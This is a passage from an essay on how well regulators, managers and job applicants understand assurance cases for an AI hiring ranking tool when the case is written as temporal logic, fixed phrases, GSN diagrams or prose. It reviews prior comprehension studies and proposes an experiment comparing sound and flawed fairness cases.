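Most of the evidence on symbolic logic comes from people with some training in computing. In an experiment at the University of Vienna, 215 students translated rules for lending, hospitals and building sites into one of three formal languages. Some used temporal logic, which has symbols for ideas such as "always" and "until". Others used a query language for monitoring events, or a set of fixed phrases that software can translate into temporal logic.

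Suppose the ranking tool must not reject anyone before a recruiter has reviewed the application. This rule might be written as the fixed phrase "review precedes rejection". In temporal logic it is `¬rejection W review`, which means no rejection occurs unless a review has come first.

The students had a week to prepare and could use their notes. Undergraduates averaged 50% for capturing the meaning of the rules with the phrases, 38% with the query language and 28% with temporal logic. Master's students and participants who had worked in industry for at least a year did about equally well with the phrases and the query language, but significantly worse with temporal logic.

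The 215-student experiment tested writing, which is probably harder than reading. In earlier experiments, 216 participants read rules and judged whether a given sequence of events satisfied them. The fixed phrases were again the easiest to understand and temporal logic was the hardest. No group in the 215-student experiment had the option of answering in ordinary English, so its results cannot show how many readers logic would exclude. But if computing students struggle with temporal logic after a week's preparation, most job applicants would probably struggle more.

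The results also suggest that machine checking does not have to exclude these readers. Software can process the fixed phrases, and it can turn the keyword sentences that Hoisl and colleagues evaluated into working tests. A provider could therefore show readers the phrases while the prover works from symbols.

Readers can still misunderstand a rule written in familiar words. "Review precedes rejection" allows the employer to leave an application unread forever, as long as the tool never rejects it. An applicant might read the phrase as a promise that a recruiter will review every application, so the provider would need to explain the difference beside it.

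### Regulators, managers and job applicants

These findings apply best to a regulator's technical staff. Like the professionals in the risk experiment, they have relevant experience and will need to look up many facts. They can also learn a notation, because they will use it again. A regulator could reasonably ask for tables of the main figures and a diagram beside the text. It should be less confident that a format that works for one page and 40 minutes will also work for a case of hundreds of pages.

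A manager may want only enough information to make a decision. Before their experiments, Labunets and colleagues interviewed 20 air traffic management professionals with an average of 17.5 years of work experience. Some said that some people need the big picture while others need operational detail, and thought a diagram usually conveyed the big picture best. The questions in the experiments were about details, so they did not test this opinion.

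Managers also have to remember what they read. Because most people reread a risk analysis only occasionally, the researchers suggest an experiment in which participants answer questions after the table or diagram is taken away. An employer who remembers the ratio of 0.86 but forgets that it applies only to office jobs could confidently misuse the ranking tool for other jobs.

The evidence is weakest for job applicants. Most participants in these experiments studied or worked in computing, and many had already used similar diagrams. Labunets and colleagues mention one study in which all participants understood written descriptions of business processes well, but only students who knew the diagram notation well understood the diagrams. Applicants are unlikely to know GSN, which is a reason to give them prose. However, a description of a process is easier to follow than an argument about selection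 rates.

### Understanding and persuasion

The British defence standard requires a case to be compelling, comprehensible and valid, but a case can have any one of these qualities without the others. An employer may accept the ranking tool's case because it looks professional, without understanding it. An applicant may understand every step and still reject the conclusion because she thinks 0.80 is too low.

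Readers' acceptance of an assurance case is a poor measure of how well they understand it. Suppose 100 employers read a sound case and another 100 read a version with a serious flaw. If the case is written in prose, 60 accept the sound version and 30 accept the flawed one. If it is drawn as a diagram, 80 accept the sound version and 75 accept the flawed one. More employers accept the case as a diagram, but those who read the diagram can hardly tell the sound version from the flawed one.

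People's opinions of a format can also differ from how well they perform with it. In earlier experiments by Labunets and colleagues, participants rated a graphical method for assessing risks as easier and more effective than a textual one, although they often did equally well with both. Labunets and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sharafi and colleagues in which people took longer to understand requirements with diagrams and were no more accurate, but still preferred them. The students whom de la Vara and colleagues tested scored somewhat higher with diagrams, yet seven of the 16 disagreed that the diagrams were easy to understand.

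Confidence can be justified. In the experiment by Scanniello and colleagues, students gave better answers when they had diagrams, and they trusted those answers more. But average confidence does not show whether people were sure of their right answers or their wrong ones. The same caution applies to the favourable survey answers from the Turing Institute's workshops.

### An experiment with the ranking tool

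Graydon proposed measuring how quickly and how well people understand a formal argument compared with an informal version of the same argument. Participants would have the same backgrounds as real readers, and a questionnaire would record their training. He also proposed measuring how long people take to judge whether evidence is good enough, and how much they agree. Assessors who agree may all be wrong, but if their judgements differ widely, some of them must be wrong.

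A version for the ranking tool could recruit safety or software assessors, hiring managers and people looking for office jobs. The experimenters would randomly assign the members of each group to one of four formats:

- a GSN diagram with a one-page key;
- symbolic logic with a definition of each symbol and the prover's result;
- a plain-language essay;
- the same essay with the diagram beside it.

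Each participant would read two short cases about different ranking tools, one sound and one flawed. In the sound case, the provider has tested the tool on 10,000 women and 10,000 men and found a ratio of 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.82 to 0.90. It claims that the true ratio is at least 0.80, but only for employers whose applicants it has compared with those in the test. In the flawed case, the provider makes the same claim from a test on 1,000 women and 1,000 men, where the interval extends down to 0.73. Half the participants would get the flawed case for the first tool, and the other half would get it for the second.

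Every format would include the interval, so all readers would have the information they needed. In the logic format, one premise would be that the accepted test record establishes the claim. The prover would then report success for both cases, and the experimenters could see whether that report reassured readers when it should not.

After each case, participants would answer these questions in order:

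1. Does the evidence support the claim that the true ratio is at least 0.80, and how sure are you?
2. What is the lowest ratio that the provider accepts?
3. If the employers' records were wrong, which claims would lose their support?
4. Which step, if any, would you challenge, and why?
5. Is the provider's minimum high enough?

The question about support comes first because asking people to look for flaws would make them more suspicious. The questions about the lowest ratio, the records and the challenged step test whether people can find a fact, follow the reasoning and spot a flaw, respectively. The final question has no correct answer. It keeps the experimenters from mistaking an applicant's objection to 0.80 for a failure to understand the case. A week later, the hiring managers could also answer from memory which employers and jobs the claim covers.

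The experiment would need about 1,080 people to test four formats on three kinds of reader. That allows 90 people for each format and kind of reader, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference if half the readers of one format found the flaw and 70% of the readers of another did. A smaller experiment could begin with assessors and job applicants, whose training probably differs most.

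| View | Result in its favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared diagram notation | All three kinds of reader trace the lost support better with the diagram than with the essay, and find the flaw at least as often | Only assessors benefit, or more readers accept the flawed case |
| Machine-checked logic | Assessors find the flaw more often because they can concentrate on the premises | The prover's success leads more readers to accept the flawed case |
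| Plain language | Applicants and managers find the flaw more often with the essay, and assessors do no worse | Readers accept both cases more often but are no better at telling them apart |

If applicants did poorly with the logic format, that would confirm Graydon's worry, but it would not refute Rushby, who wants to keep a readable version beside the proof. If the essay with a diagram worked best, the provider would have a reason to publish both.

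Several writers should prepare the argument in each format, and supporters of that format should check their work. Otherwise, the essay might do better only because its author wrote well.
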